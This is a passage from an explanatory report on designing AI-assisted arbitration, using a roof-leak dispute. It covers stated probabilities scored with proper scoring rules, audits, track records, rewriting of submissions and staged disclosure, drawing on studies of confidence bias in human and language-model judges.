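Rewriting the parties' statements, telling the judge to disregard a party's expressed certainty, and using evidence-anchored rubrics are all meant to keep that certainty from affecting the verdict. With accountable probabilities, each party states how likely its own claims are to be true. Its certainty can then affect the verdict, but the party is penalized if that certainty proves misplaced.

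### Numbers in place of markers

A form for the leak dispute could have the parties write each claim without certainty markers and put a probability beside it. The contractor might give 0.9 to "The storm caused the leak," and the homeowner 0.6 to "The flashing was loose." People use "I think" for very different degrees of belief, but 0.6 has a fixed meaning. If someone is well calibrated, about 60% of the claims they give 0.6 will turn out to be true, and the same holds for their other probabilities.

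The parties should also give probabilities for claims that somebody can check. "The storm caused the leak" is a poor choice because the storm and loose flashing may both have contributed. "Water would have come in that night even if the flashing had been sound" is better because a roofer could at least try to answer yes or no.

Stating confidence in numbers instead of words does little on its own. In *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*, 634 people each attempted 16 lineup identifications and gave their confidence on a numeric scale, on a verbal scale or in their own words. Confidence predicted accuracy even when people used their own words, and earlier research had found verbal reports to be as informative as numeric ones.

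The main advantage of a number is that somebody can score it afterward. If nobody does, the contractor risks no more by writing "0.95" than by writing "unquestionably", and the number is just another marker of certainty. In the experiments by Sah and colleagues, advisers stated their confidence as percentages, which averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for cautious ones. Participants who received no feedback moved their estimates an average of 93% of the way toward a confident adviser's figure but only 60% of the way toward a cautious adviser's, whether or not the adviser was accurate.

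### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule sets a reward or penalty based on the probability someone stated and what turned out to be true. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls a rule proper if people can't expect a better score than they get by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives them a worse expected score.

The Brier penalty is strictly proper:

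penalty = L(r − y)²

Here r is the stated probability, y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and L is the largest possible penalty. Suppose a party believes its claim has probability q. It expects to pay L(1 − r)² with probability q and Lr² with probability 1 − q, so

expected penalty = L[q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²] = L[(r − q)² + q(1 − q)]

The party can't reduce the term q(1 − q), because it doesn't depend on r. The term (r − q)² is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise, so the party minimizes its expected penalty by reporting honestly.

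Suppose L is $20,000 and the homeowner is 60% sure that the flashing was loose.

| Stated probability | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.6 | $3,200 | $7,200 | $4,800 |
| 0.9 | $200 | $16,200 | $6,600 |
| 1 | $0 | $20,000 | $8,000 |

The penalty has to use the squared error. If it were proportional to the error itself, the homeowner would expect to pay $9,600 for stating 0.6 but only $8,000 for stating 1, and so would do best by claiming to be certain.

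Even an honest homeowner expects to lose $4,800 under the Brier penalty. The tribunal could offset this loss by giving each party a flat credit of $5,000. The credit wouldn't change the best report, because a party would receive it whatever number it stated. A party that stated 0.5 would then break even, and an honest report of 0.6 would earn $200 on average.

### The stake in winning

The calculation so far assumes that the homeowner cares only about the penalty. Boutilier studies what happens when forecasters also care about the decision. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. A forecaster with ties to the hall's owner has a reason to exaggerate that chance.

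Both parties to a dispute are in the forecaster's position. Suppose a party gains B for each unit of stated probability. For example, if raising the number from 0 to 1 would increase the homeowner's chance of winning a $10,000 award by 20 percentage points, B is $2,000. Suppose too that someone finds out the truth only with probability a, the audit probability. The party's expected result is then

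Br − aL[(r − q)² + q(1 − q)]

A small increase in r brings in B per unit and adds 2aL(r − q) per unit to the expected penalty. The party does best where the two are equal:

r = q + B / (2aL), up to a maximum of 1

The table applies this to a homeowner who is 60% sure, with B at $2,000 and L at $20,000.

| Audit probability | Inflation | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
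| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1 (the formula gives 1.10) |

If auditors check every claim, the homeowner exaggerates slightly. If they check one claim in ten, the homeowner claims certainty.

A larger penalty could make up for rare audits. With one case in ten audited, raising L to $200,000 would bring the inflation back to 0.05. But a homeowner who stated 0.65 and was wrong would owe $84,500 over a $10,000 dispute. Few tribunals would order that, and a party that couldn't pay it would have little reason to fear it.

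#### When the judge can correct for inflation

A judge that knows B, a and L can subtract the inflation. If auditors check every claim, the judge reads 0.65 as 0.6 and recovers what the homeowner believes. A homeowner who honestly wrote 0.6 would look only 55% sure to that judge, so even parties who would prefer to be honest have to exaggerate. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* finds the same pattern in a more general model, where the costs of lying can include random audits. Senders almost always overstate their case, but the receiver expects this and allows for it.

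The correction fails for parties who report the maximum of 1. With an audit of every claim, this affects only those who are at least 95% sure. With one audit in ten, it affects everyone who is at least 50% sure, which probably includes most people who take a dispute to arbitration. The judge then sees the same report of 1 from a homeowner who is guessing and from one who watched the water come in, and no formula can tell them apart. In the more general model, some senders cluster on the highest messages however strong the deterrent to lying is, and more of them do so as it weakens.

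The judge also has to know each party's stake. Suppose the contractor is 55% sure but has a reputation to protect, so B is $6,000. With an audit of every claim, the contractor states 0.70, while the homeowner, who is 60% sure, states 0.65. The contractor is less certain but states the higher number, and that number would still be higher if the judge subtracted 0.05 from both.

Boutilier proposes a compensation rule, a payment that combines with the person's own interest in the decision to form a proper score. For the leak, the tribunal could charge the homeowner a fee of $2,000 times the stated probability. The fee cancels the gain from stating a higher number, so the homeowner again does best by being honest, even if audits are rare. But the fee has to match the stake. If the tribunal charged $1,500 when B was really $2,000, the homeowner would still add 0.0125 to the probability if every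 claim were audited, and 0.125 if one in ten were. Boutilier shows that limits on the uncertainty about a person's interests also limit how far that person will misreport and how much this harms the decision.

Treating B as constant is a simplification, since a verdict is usually all or nothing. Suppose the homeowner knows that the judge will award $10,000 for a stated probability of 0.7 or more, and nothing below that. Moving from 0.6 to 0.7 adds only $200 to the expected penalty, even with an audit of every claim, so the homeowner will state 0.7. A constant B better describes a party that doesn't know how close the case is. The judge should therefore avoid any threshold the parties know about and give their numbers only modest weight.

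### Scoring the parties against the judge's verdict

The easiest way to score the parties is to treat the judge's verdict as the truth. Every case then has an answer to score against, and no one has to open the roof to check the claim. But this is circular, because the penalty depends on whether the party wins rather than on whether its claim is true.

If p is the party's chance of winning, the expected penalty becomes

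L[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)]

The party now does best by stating p, whatever it believes about the roof. In a made-up case, the homeowner saw the water come in but has no photograph, and the contractor doubts the storm explanation but has excellent records.

| Party | Belief in its own claim | Chance of winning | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Contractor | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

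These reports contain the parties' predictions about the judge. If the judge treats them as evidence about the leak, it mistakes the effects of its own tendencies for confirmation. For example, if a judge favors confident writing, parties who write confidently would expect to win and so report high numbers.

The penalty deters exaggeration less if stating a higher probability makes a party more likely to win. Suppose a party that states 0.5 wins half the time, and its chance of winning rises by 4 percentage points for each 0.1 it adds. If it states 1, it wins 70% of the time, so its expected penalty is $6,000, only $1,000 more than for stating 0.5. If the number had no effect on the verdict, the difference would be $5,000. If the chance of winning rose by 6 points for each 0.1, the expected penalty would be $4,000 for stating 1 and $5,000 for stating 0.5, so the penalty would encourage exaggeration.

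A second language model's verdict might not be a reliable substitute for the truth. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used six AI judges to decide policy debates between models. The judges disagreed with one another about the same debate, and individual judges gave different verdicts on identical debates. Newer judges may be more consistent, but two consistent models can still prefer the same style. A human arbitrator's award is not fully independent either if the arbitrator started from the model's draft.

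### Audits, track records and cost penalties

To avoid the circularity, the tribunal needs evidence of the truth that doesn't come from the verdict. This evidence could come from independent audits, the records of parties who appear repeatedly, or exhibits that expose a false claim during the case.

| Consequence | How the tribunal learns the truth | Parties it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
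| Independent audit | An inspector examines the roof | All | Cost, and claims that nobody can check any longer |
| Track record | Audits of earlier claims | Repeat parties | Small samples, and claims chosen to improve the record |
| Cost penalty | An exhibit disproves the claim | All, but only if someone finds the exhibit | Rare exposure, and fines that reward bunching |

#### Independent audits

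To audit the leak case, a roofer who has not seen the submissions, the parties' probabilities or the verdict could lift the tiles and test the joint with a hose. The tribunal should choose which cases to audit at random, regardless of who won. Otherwise, a finding for the homeowner might lead to repairs that reveal the truth, while a finding for the contractor would leave the roof unopened. The contractor could then state a high probability partly to avoid being checked. Boutilier's model avoids this problem by assuming that the outcome becomes known whatever the decision.

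An inspection can't check every claim. If somebody has already replaced the flashing, the roofer can't tell whether it was loose. Parties who foresee this could exaggerate most about the claims that are hardest to check, so the tribunal would need to preserve evidence or put less weight on the probabilities given for those claims. If the inspection is cheap enough, it makes more sense to do it before the verdict and decide the case on the result.

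#### Track records

A contractor or an insurer may appear in many disputes. If audits show that only 60% of the claims it gave a probability of 0.9 were true, the judge can read its next 0.9 as roughly 0.6. The judge can do this without knowing why the party exaggerates or how much it stands to gain, but the correction assumes that the party's habits stay the same and that the new claim resembles the old ones.

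Small records are unreliable. Suppose auditors check ten claims that a party rated at 0.9. If the party is well calibrated, there is still a 7% chance that seven or fewer prove true. If only 70% of its claims are true, there is a 15% chance that nine or ten prove true and the party looks well calibrated. A party could also improve its record by making easy claims, such as that it rained during the storm, so the record should include only claims that mattered to the outcome.

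Some evidence suggests that people protect their credibility when they expect to need it again. In a joint-venture experiment, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, gave leaders private information about the returns on an investment. Investing was often better for the leader than for the followers, and the leader could recommend it at no cost. Leaders sometimes chose not to recommend investing, even when the recommendation might have been profitable, in order to manage their credibility.

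But caring about their reputation doesn't make people fully honest. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyzes experts who want to be thought well informed. These experts typically don't want to report truthfully what they observed, and in equilibrium they can credibly communicate only part of it. A reputation is an observer's guess about how well informed somebody is, and the reports that improve that guess need not be the ones that a proper scoring rule rewards. A tribunal that keeps track records should therefore calculate them with a fixed, published formula instead of relying on a general impression.

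The homeowner may never appear in another dispute, so they have no record to make their probabilities more credible or to discourage them from exaggerating. A bad record for the contractor could help the homeowner, but if the contractor's record is good, the judge may give their 0.9 more weight than the same number from an honest stranger. That may be accurate on average, but it gives repeat parties an advantage that newcomers have no way to earn.

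#### Cost penalties

A tribunal could order a party that gave a claim a high probability to pay part of the other side's costs if an exhibit then disproved the claim. For example, the contractor might give 0.95 to "I inspected the flashing in March," and the homeowner might produce the contractor's message cancelling the visit. This penalty needs no separate inspection and works in a party's first case.

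The form of the penalty affects which probabilities the parties state. Suppose a party pays a fixed $3,000 if it states more than 0.9 and someone proves it wrong, and pays nothing at 0.9 or below. With B at $2,000, no party has a reason to state less than 0.9, and going from 0.9 to 1 gains another $200. If every false claim came to light, only parties who were more than 93% sure would state 1. If only one false claim in ten did, anyone more than 33% sure would state 1. The judge would therefore see almost nothing but 0.9 and 1. A Brier penalty avoids the bunching at 0.9, but it needs to apply to true claims as well as false ones, and exhibits may not show whether a claim is true or false.

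A party's risk of being penalized also depends on its opponent. A contractor with a lawyer and a filing system will find more of the homeowner's mistakes than the homeowner will find of the contractor's, so the same rule can penalize the homeowner more.

Random audits with a modest penalty look like the soundest basis for holding parties to account, because they check whether claims are true and can apply to both sides. The results can also be used to build track records. Cost penalties are better kept for claims that an exhibit plainly disproves, since a broad threat of having to pay costs could deter a party with an honest but uncertain case.

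### How people treat confident speakers who prove wrong

Formal penalties might be unnecessary if parties automatically lost credibility for being confident and wrong. Experiments suggest that people often do, provided the error comes to light and they can't disown the claim.

In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), 444 people chose a partner for a task with a cash prize. One candidate was confident about a practice test and the other was cautious. In one version, the confident candidate wrote or said that they had beaten the vast majority, while the cautious one expected a below-average score. In the other, short videos showed the difference through posture and tone of voice. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average, and chose again.

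| Expression of confidence | Chose the confident candidate at first | Chose the confident candidate after seeing the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 68% | 40% |
| Posture and voice | 69% | 67% |

A repeat with 201 people and a different task gave similar results, with a fall from 59% to 36% for words and from 69% to 66% for posture and voice. Tenney and colleagues propose that plausible deniability explains the difference. An expansive posture isn't tied to a particular claim, so nobody can prove it wrong. In a later experiment, this kind of overconfidence did hurt the person showing it when it was clearly tied to a testable claim.

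A vague booster such as "clearly" may help a party avoid being held to account in a written submission, much as posture can in person. A contractor who wrote "this was clearly a severe storm" can later say that the sentence was never about the flashing, but couldn't say so after giving 0.95 to "the flashing was sound". This is a reason to attach each probability to one specific claim instead of asking how confident a party is in its case overall.

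*Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) interprets confidence as a kind of pledge, in which speakers accept a penalty if they turn out to be wrong. In the experiments, two people gave the same advice, one confidently and one not. Participants tended to follow the confident adviser, but when the advice proved bad, they trusted the other one more. The confident adviser also lost more trust than an adviser whom participants had followed for competence rather than confidence.

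The loss of trust can spread to other claims. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reports that errors damaged a witness's overall credibility more when the witness had been confident about them. *The Psychologist* describes one of the experiments, in which two witnesses disagreed about a car accident. People found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. They then found the unconfident witness more credible.

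The tribunal could therefore test the parties within a single case, with little effort. Before they see each other's exhibits, it could ask them for probabilities on several claims, including some that the exhibits will settle. If the contractor gives a probability of 0.95 to a wind speed that the weather record contradicts, the judge has a reason to discount the contractor's other probabilities. A few such claims are weak evidence, though, and a party may know much more about the weather than about the flashing.

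People don't always punish overconfidence when left to do so informally. Sah and colleagues describe an earlier study of stock forecasts in which the overconfident adviser's probabilities were only 15 percentage points higher than the moderate adviser's. Participants still preferred the overconfident adviser after seeing how the stocks performed. Sah and colleagues suggest the exaggeration may have been too small to notice. But an extra 15 points could easily decide a close dispute, so a tribunal should calculate scores rather than rely on the judge's sense of who has been exaggerating.

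Accountability can also fail because people are reluctant to check confident advisers, as mentioned earlier. When participants had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback, 35% of those with a confident adviser did so at least once, compared with 53% of those with a cautious one. A judge that chose which claims to audit might similarly examine the homeowner's 0.6 and let the contractor's 0.95 pass, which is another reason to select audits at random. None of these studies tested language-model judges, which may respond differently to an exposed error.

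### Sincere overconfidence

A proper penalty encourages people to report what they believe, but wanting to win can change the belief. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) had people do a difficult cognitive task, then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. In private, this half reported more confidence in their performance than the others did. They had an incentive to report accurately, so they seem to have persuaded themselves. A contractor preparing for a dispute could honestly move from believing 0.5 to believing 0.7 in the same way, and the inflation formula would start from a belief that was already too high.

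Language models that argue for one side also overestimate their chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates between ten models on six policy motions. After each of three rounds, the models privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% at the end. Since only one side can win, the average across both sides should have been 50%. In 61.7% of the debates, both models ended at 75% or higher.

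Average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2% when each model debated a copy of itself, so differences in ability don't explain this. When the prompt also stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%. When the prompt instead told the models to consider why the opponent could win, it rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%. A chatbot that helps a party choose a probability should probably receive a similar instruction. These are older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so current ones may do better.

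The models predicted who would win, not which side was right, so the study measures overconfidence about a verdict. The bets also had no real consequence, although the prompt told the models to think of them as dollars. Bets that the opponent could see rose from 63.5% to 74.2%, much like the private bets in the other debates between identical models. Visibility alone didn't make the models cautious, so it can't replace a penalty.

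In a real dispute, both parties can honestly give high probabilities because they may have different evidence. The homeowner may have seen water beside the chimney, and the contractor may have checked the flashing the week before, so each could be 80% sure of being right. Different evidence is a weaker explanation for the debating models' high numbers, because they could read the same transcript except for the opponent's latest speech. A judge should also not divide each number by the total to make the two add up to 1, because a party could then increase its own share and reduce its opponent's just by stating a higher number.

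#### Training and testing models

Developers could use the Brier penalty in training. A model would answer a question, state the probability that its answer is correct, and lose reward in proportion to the squared error. This requires questions with known answers. It would teach the model how reliable its own answers are, but a chatbot drafting the contractor's submission also has to judge how far to trust the contractor. Ordinary training can have the opposite effect. Prasad and Nguyen cite research in which training on human preferences led models to express high certainty even when they were wrong.

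The judge needs testing too, because it could treat "0.95" as a booster. A tester could keep the exhibits fixed, swap the parties' numbers, and state in the file that nobody will check the numbers. The verdicts should stay the same. In a second version, the file would include a record showing that one party's claims at 0.95 are true 95% of the time and the other's only 60%. A good judge would give weight to the first party's number and discount the second's. A judge that reacted to the numbers identically in both versions would be responding to their size and not to the parties' accountability for them.

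### What a number leaves out

#### Unequal skill and unequal risk

Stating probabilities is a skill, so the penalty can punish inexperience as well as exaggeration. Suppose the homeowner's evidence justifies 0.6, but the homeowner has never thought in percentages and writes 0.9. With L at $20,000 and an audit of every claim, the mistake adds $1,800 to the expected penalty. A contractor who has a lawyer, or who has learned over years of work how often leaks turn out to be storm damage, may avoid it. Practice questions with immediate feedback could help. A short list of options such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 could also help, although it would discard finer differences.

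The penalty also affects richer and poorer parties differently. Stating 0.5 leads to the same Brier penalty whether the claim is true or false, so a cautious party can limit its risk by moving toward 0.5. In a standard economic model where each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount to a person, a homeowner with $25,000 who is 90% sure would state about 0.81, even with no stake in the verdict. A contractor with $1 million and the same belief would state 0.90. The poorer party sounds less certain for reasons unrelated to the roof, and asking for probabilities was supposed to remove that kind of difference.

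A smaller L would reduce this effect but allow more inflation. Sah and colleagues rewarded participants' own estimates with lottery tickets for a $100 prize instead of cash. In theory, this largely removes the effect of attitudes to risk, because a person who can only win or lose one fixed prize does best by maximizing the chance of winning it. However, a tribunal seems unlikely to settle costs by lottery.

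#### Reasons and sources

A homeowner might give a probability of 0.6 because the photograph is blurred, because the inspector seemed unsure, or because nobody has been on the roof since the storm. Each reason calls for a different response from the judge, such as requesting a sharper photograph, questioning the inspector or ordering an inspection. The judge cannot tell from the number alone which response is needed, or whether the homeowner is relying only on exhibits the judge already has.

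Reasons also affect how fairly we can judge an error. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, gave 108 people statements from a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident, who both identified the same passenger. At first, 63% believed the confident one. This fell to 22% when participants learned that both witnesses had picked the wrong person, but returned to 63% when they learned that the passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver. In their other experiment, both witnesses were right, and 74% believed the confident one. This fell to 49% after video showed that neither witness could have seen the passenger's face.

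MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney likewise conclude that credibility depends on whether people were justified in their beliefs. A scoring rule uses only the stated probability and the outcome. It would penalize a homeowner who reasonably relied on a mistaken inspector as much as one who wildly guessed the same number, and it would not penalize a contractor who claimed certainty without looking at the roof and happened to be right. Over many cases, luck evens out and parties with good reasons should get better scores, but the homeowner may have only one case.

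The form could therefore ask for a short explanation beside each number, such as "0.6, because nobody has been up there since the storm." The judge would then know what might settle the question, and an auditor could tell a reasonable error from a reckless one. But the contractor could also use the explanation to add words like "unquestionably" again.

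## Combining the measures and keeping what was removed

A tribunal that asks the parties for probabilities can also rewrite the accompanying explanations to remove words like "unquestionably". An instruction to disregard expressions of certainty can cover those the rewriter missed, and a restatement that lists each claim's source gives the judge a starting point for applying an evidence-anchored rubric. But some of the measures interfere with each other.

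### Where the measures conflict

Rewriting undermines quotation checks. A program can confirm that the judge quoted its text word for word, but if that text is a restatement, the match shows only that the rewriter wrote those words. If the rewriter turns "I think the flashing was loose" into "The homeowner states that all the flashing was loose," the judge could quote the new sentence exactly and still hold the homeowner to a claim they never made.

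Each restated claim therefore needs a link to its original, such as "H1, from the homeowner's first sentence". The program checks the quotation against H1, and the arbitrator can follow the link to see what the homeowner wrote. The judge shouldn't be able to open the link before it reaches a verdict, because it would then read the markers the rewriter removed.

Rewriting can also delete stated probabilities. "I am 60% sure that the flashing was loose" expresses a level of certainty, so a rewriter that follows its instructions will remove the number. The simplest solution is for the parties to enter their probabilities on a separate form that the rewriter never receives.

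An instruction to disregard expressions of certainty may then lead the judge to ignore the form, since a probability of 0.6 is itself such an expression. Ignoring it would remove the incentive to inflate probabilities, but the judge would learn nothing from the honest numbers that resulted. The instruction should apply only to wording, and a separate rule should set how much weight to give a probability based on the audits or track record behind it.

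An instruction to ignore how a party presents its evidence can also interfere with a rubric, because a judge following the instruction may stop assessing how complete the evidence is.

### Tests of combined measures

No published experiment appears to have combined any of these four measures and tested the result for confidence bias. Yin and colleagues tested a named warning and self-review separately and left the combination to future work.

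Soumik tested a combination, although not for expressions of certainty. The judge scored five criteria and reasoned step by step in a single prompt. It received the prompt twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. The table shows agreement with human preferences on ordinary chatbot answers, and accuracy on pairs in which the worse answer was misleadingly attractive.

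| Judge | Ordinary answers: basic prompt | Ordinary answers: combination | Misleading answers: basic prompt | Misleading answers: reasoning only | Misleading answers: combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
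| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

The combination clearly helped three judges on ordinary answers, but on the misleading ones all five did better with reasoning alone. The likely cause is the tie rule, which discards a correct verdict whenever the judge gives a different one with the order reversed. A tribunal can't assume that the benefits of several measures add up.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, come closest to comparing rewriting with a disregard instruction. They studied source labels and citation markers, which can make an answer look better supported than it is. In each of 100 pairs of answers, both were correct, but the plain one gave all its supporting steps, while the other had citations but left out or weakened a step. Both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of the pairs.

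The prompts told the judges, with increasing strictness, to ignore citations. Under a prompt that put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better answer in only 71.5% of comparisons and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 79.0%, and they called the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, which the researchers included as a stress test, these figures fell to between 11% and 15%, and GPT-5.5's fell to 2%. The judges hardly ever chose the worse answer, so a test that counted only wins for citations would have made the strict prompts look successful. The judges still recognized plainly wrong answers at least 93% of the time, and lost accuracy only when the answers differed moderately in support, as is common in disputes.

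Rewriting avoided most of this loss. A model turned each answer into a neutral record that did not display citations, and compared the records in a separate run. Five judges then chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons. This worked because the records showed how complete each answer's support was. Zhao and colleagues found that a version designed to preserve only correctness could lose that information.

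They also acknowledge that noting missing support in the record is already part of judging the dispute. In the leak dispute, the rewriter should therefore note only what anyone can verify, such as "no exhibit cited".

### Staged disclosure

Even a good restatement loses something the judge may need. Staged disclosure keeps the original wording and shows it to the judge later. The judge first records a provisional verdict based on the neutral text and the exhibits, then reads the original submissions and must justify any change. If the verdict changes, the arbitrator can see when it changed and what reason the judge gave.

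#### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists face a similar problem when they need information that could also bias them. An analyst who knows the suspect's DNA profile may be more inclined to find it in an ambiguous sample, such as a mixture from several people. Krane, Ford and colleagues proposed a procedure for such samples in *Sequential Unmasking* (2008).

Under their proposal, the analyst first interprets the crime-scene sample alone. The analyst records which genetic variants it contains, how many people contributed and whether the test may have missed anything, then lists the variants that would include or exclude a person. The analyst next sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be present, such as the victim. The analyst sees the suspect's profile only after the laboratory has calculated how common the remaining possible contributors are in the population.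 A case manager who knows the whole case decides what to test and controls what the analyst sees.

This procedure let analysts revise their first interpretation freely as long as they documented the changes. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) object that documentation doesn't prevent biased changes and only makes possible bias easier to see. But they don't want to forbid changes, because a suspect's profile can alert the analyst to a real mistake.

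Their version, linear sequential unmasking, has analysts state how confident they are in their first interpretation. Analysts can then easily revise a tentative judgment, but changing a firm one may require a blind review by another examiner. They also suggest limiting the number of changes analysts can make, or letting analysts add to the first analysis but not delete from it. A judge in the leak dispute could likewise mark its provisional verdict as close or clear, and changing a clear verdict would require a second opinion.

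The order of the other information matters too. *Biased and Biasing* recommends starting with evidence that is relevant, objective and less likely to bias the reader, so a detective should watch a video recording before reading eyewitness statements. By the same reasoning, the judge should describe the photograph and the weather record before it reads either party's claims, even if those claims have been neutralized.

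#### Evidence on sequential unmasking

The case for sequential unmasking rests more on general psychology than on tests of the procedure. Soon after the proposal, the biologist Jeffrey Wells pointed out that nobody knew how often the bias occurred in DNA analysis, so nobody would know whether the new policy had helped. Krane and colleagues replied that people in many fields interpret data to fit their expectations, and that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts were immune. Brent Ostrum then reviewed the studies they had cited and found that several had tested only students, and that the two on qualified fingerprint experts had five and six participants.

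Later results are mixed. In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues, 2024), fingerprint experts and students compared prints with varying amounts of information about the case. Hiding that information or redacting the irrelevant parts had no effect. But *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (Thompson, 2018) reports an experiment in which 46 bloodstain examiners each judged 12 patterns of known origin. Other scientific evidence and information from the investigation influenced their conclusions, but a colleague's opinion did not.

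Neither experiment compared the accuracy of a full unmasking sequence with ordinary practice, and no published test appears to have done so. A New Zealand laboratory tried a procedure for managing such information and found it workable, but that doesn't show that the procedure prevents errors.

Thompson also worked on a definition of task-relevant information that helps in deciding what to hold back. Under this definition, information is task-relevant only if it helps the examiner draw conclusions from the designated physical evidence by correctly applying an accepted method. Neither party's certainty is task-relevant if the judge has to decide what the photograph shows, but the homeowner's own doubts may be if the judge has to decide how far to believe the homeowner's account of the night.

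### Resistance to late information

Staged disclosure works only if the judge responds properly to information it receives late. The closest evidence comes from *Faithful or Fabricated?*, which tested judges on pairs of summaries, one labeled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older type of program. The judges first gave a verdict with the labels swapped. The researchers then corrected the labels, left the summaries unchanged and asked again. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

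| Judge | Direct verdict | Criteria alone | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

The judges with locked evidence, which had to score from notes they could no longer edit, were far more stable. Some of that stability may come from a general reluctance to choose, since they called most pairs a tie even without labels. The labels also concerned authorship, not certainty.

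The labels themselves may not explain the changes under direct verdicts. When Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B saw only one set of labels, they favored the same side in all 1,000 pairs, whether the labels were right or wrong. Yet they changed 76% and 82% of their verdicts after the correction. Being asked again, or told that something had been wrong, may have been enough to make them switch. A judge of the leak could similarly abandon a sound verdict just because a second stage seems to require a different answer.

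Resistance to late information is valuable when that information is irrelevant. In most of the study's tests, the same language model had written both summaries, so the labels gave no reason to prefer either, and a judge was right to ignore the correction. If the original submissions in the leak dispute add only "unquestionably" and "I think", the provisional verdict should stand.

But the same resistance would be a fault if the original wording revealed that the homeowner had watched the water come in, or that the contractor had conceded something. The study included no late information that deserved weight, so it can't distinguish a judge that resists irrelevant cues from one that resists any late information. There is some reason to worry about the second, since the warning not to defer to earlier reviews, described in the discussion of rubrics, also made judges less likely to accept correct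 reviews.

A judge's bias toward its own verdict doesn't seem to be the main danger, at least for one strong judge. Yin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review verdicts that they described either as its own or as another model's. Across seven biases, the choice of description changed the model's performance after the review by at most 0.8 percentage points.

To test staged disclosure, a researcher could use three versions of the second stage. One would repeat the neutral text, one would restore only the markers, and one would restore a fact that the rewriter had dropped. The first version measures how often the judge changes its verdict without new information. A good judge would change its verdict no more often than that when it saw the markers, and considerably more often when it saw a fact that affected the outcome.

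### The leak dispute from filing to award

Suppose the contractor's submission reads, "A little water perhaps got past the flashing, but the storm unquestionably caused the leak." The homeowner's submission is unchanged, and the homeowner has to prove that loose flashing let the water in. The sequence below adds one safeguard to staged disclosure. If the original wording reveals a mistake in the restatement, the arbitrator corrects it, and the model decides the case again in a new run, with no memory of the earlier ones.

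| Step | What the judge sees | What the tribunal holds back | Who can correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restatement | Nothing | Everything | The parties, who check both restatements against the originals |
| 2. Exhibits | The exhibits and the question of what caused the leak | The parties' claims and probabilities | The arbitrator, who compares the judge's notes with the exhibits |
| 3. Provisional verdict | The exhibits, the neutral claims and the burden of proof | The original wording and the probabilities | The arbitrator, who checks each citation |
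| 4. Original wording | Everything from step 3 and the original submissions | The probabilities | The judge, who reports omissions, and the arbitrator, who amends the restatement |
| 5. Fresh verdict | The exhibits and the amended claims | The original wording and the probabilities | The arbitrator, who compares the two verdicts |
| 6. Probabilities | Everything from step 5, the numbers and any audit record | The original wording | The arbitrator, who checks the record |

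At step 1, the rewriter asks the homeowner whether the loose flashing let the water in, and the homeowner adds that claim. The rewriter also mistakenly treats "A little water perhaps got past the flashing" as a hedge and removes it, leaving only "The contractor states that the storm caused the leak." The contractor has no reason to object. The homeowner could catch the omission but overlooks it.

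At step 2, the judge describes the exhibits, which have the same contents as in the discussion of rubrics. The inspector's email keeps its original wording, including the hedges, because it is evidence and not a party's submission.

At step 3, the judge finds good support for loose flashing but none for the water's route. The homeowner has the burden of proof, so the provisional verdict goes to the contractor, and the judge marks it as close.

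At step 4, the judge reads both parties' original submissions. If it finds that the restatement left out or misstated a claim, source, limit, concession or reason for doubt, it may propose a change, but it must quote the sentence. It may not rely on "unquestionably" or an unexplained "I think". Here it reports that the restatement omitted the contractor's concession. The arbitrator follows the link, agrees, and adds to the restatement that the contractor accepts that a little water may have got past the flashing.

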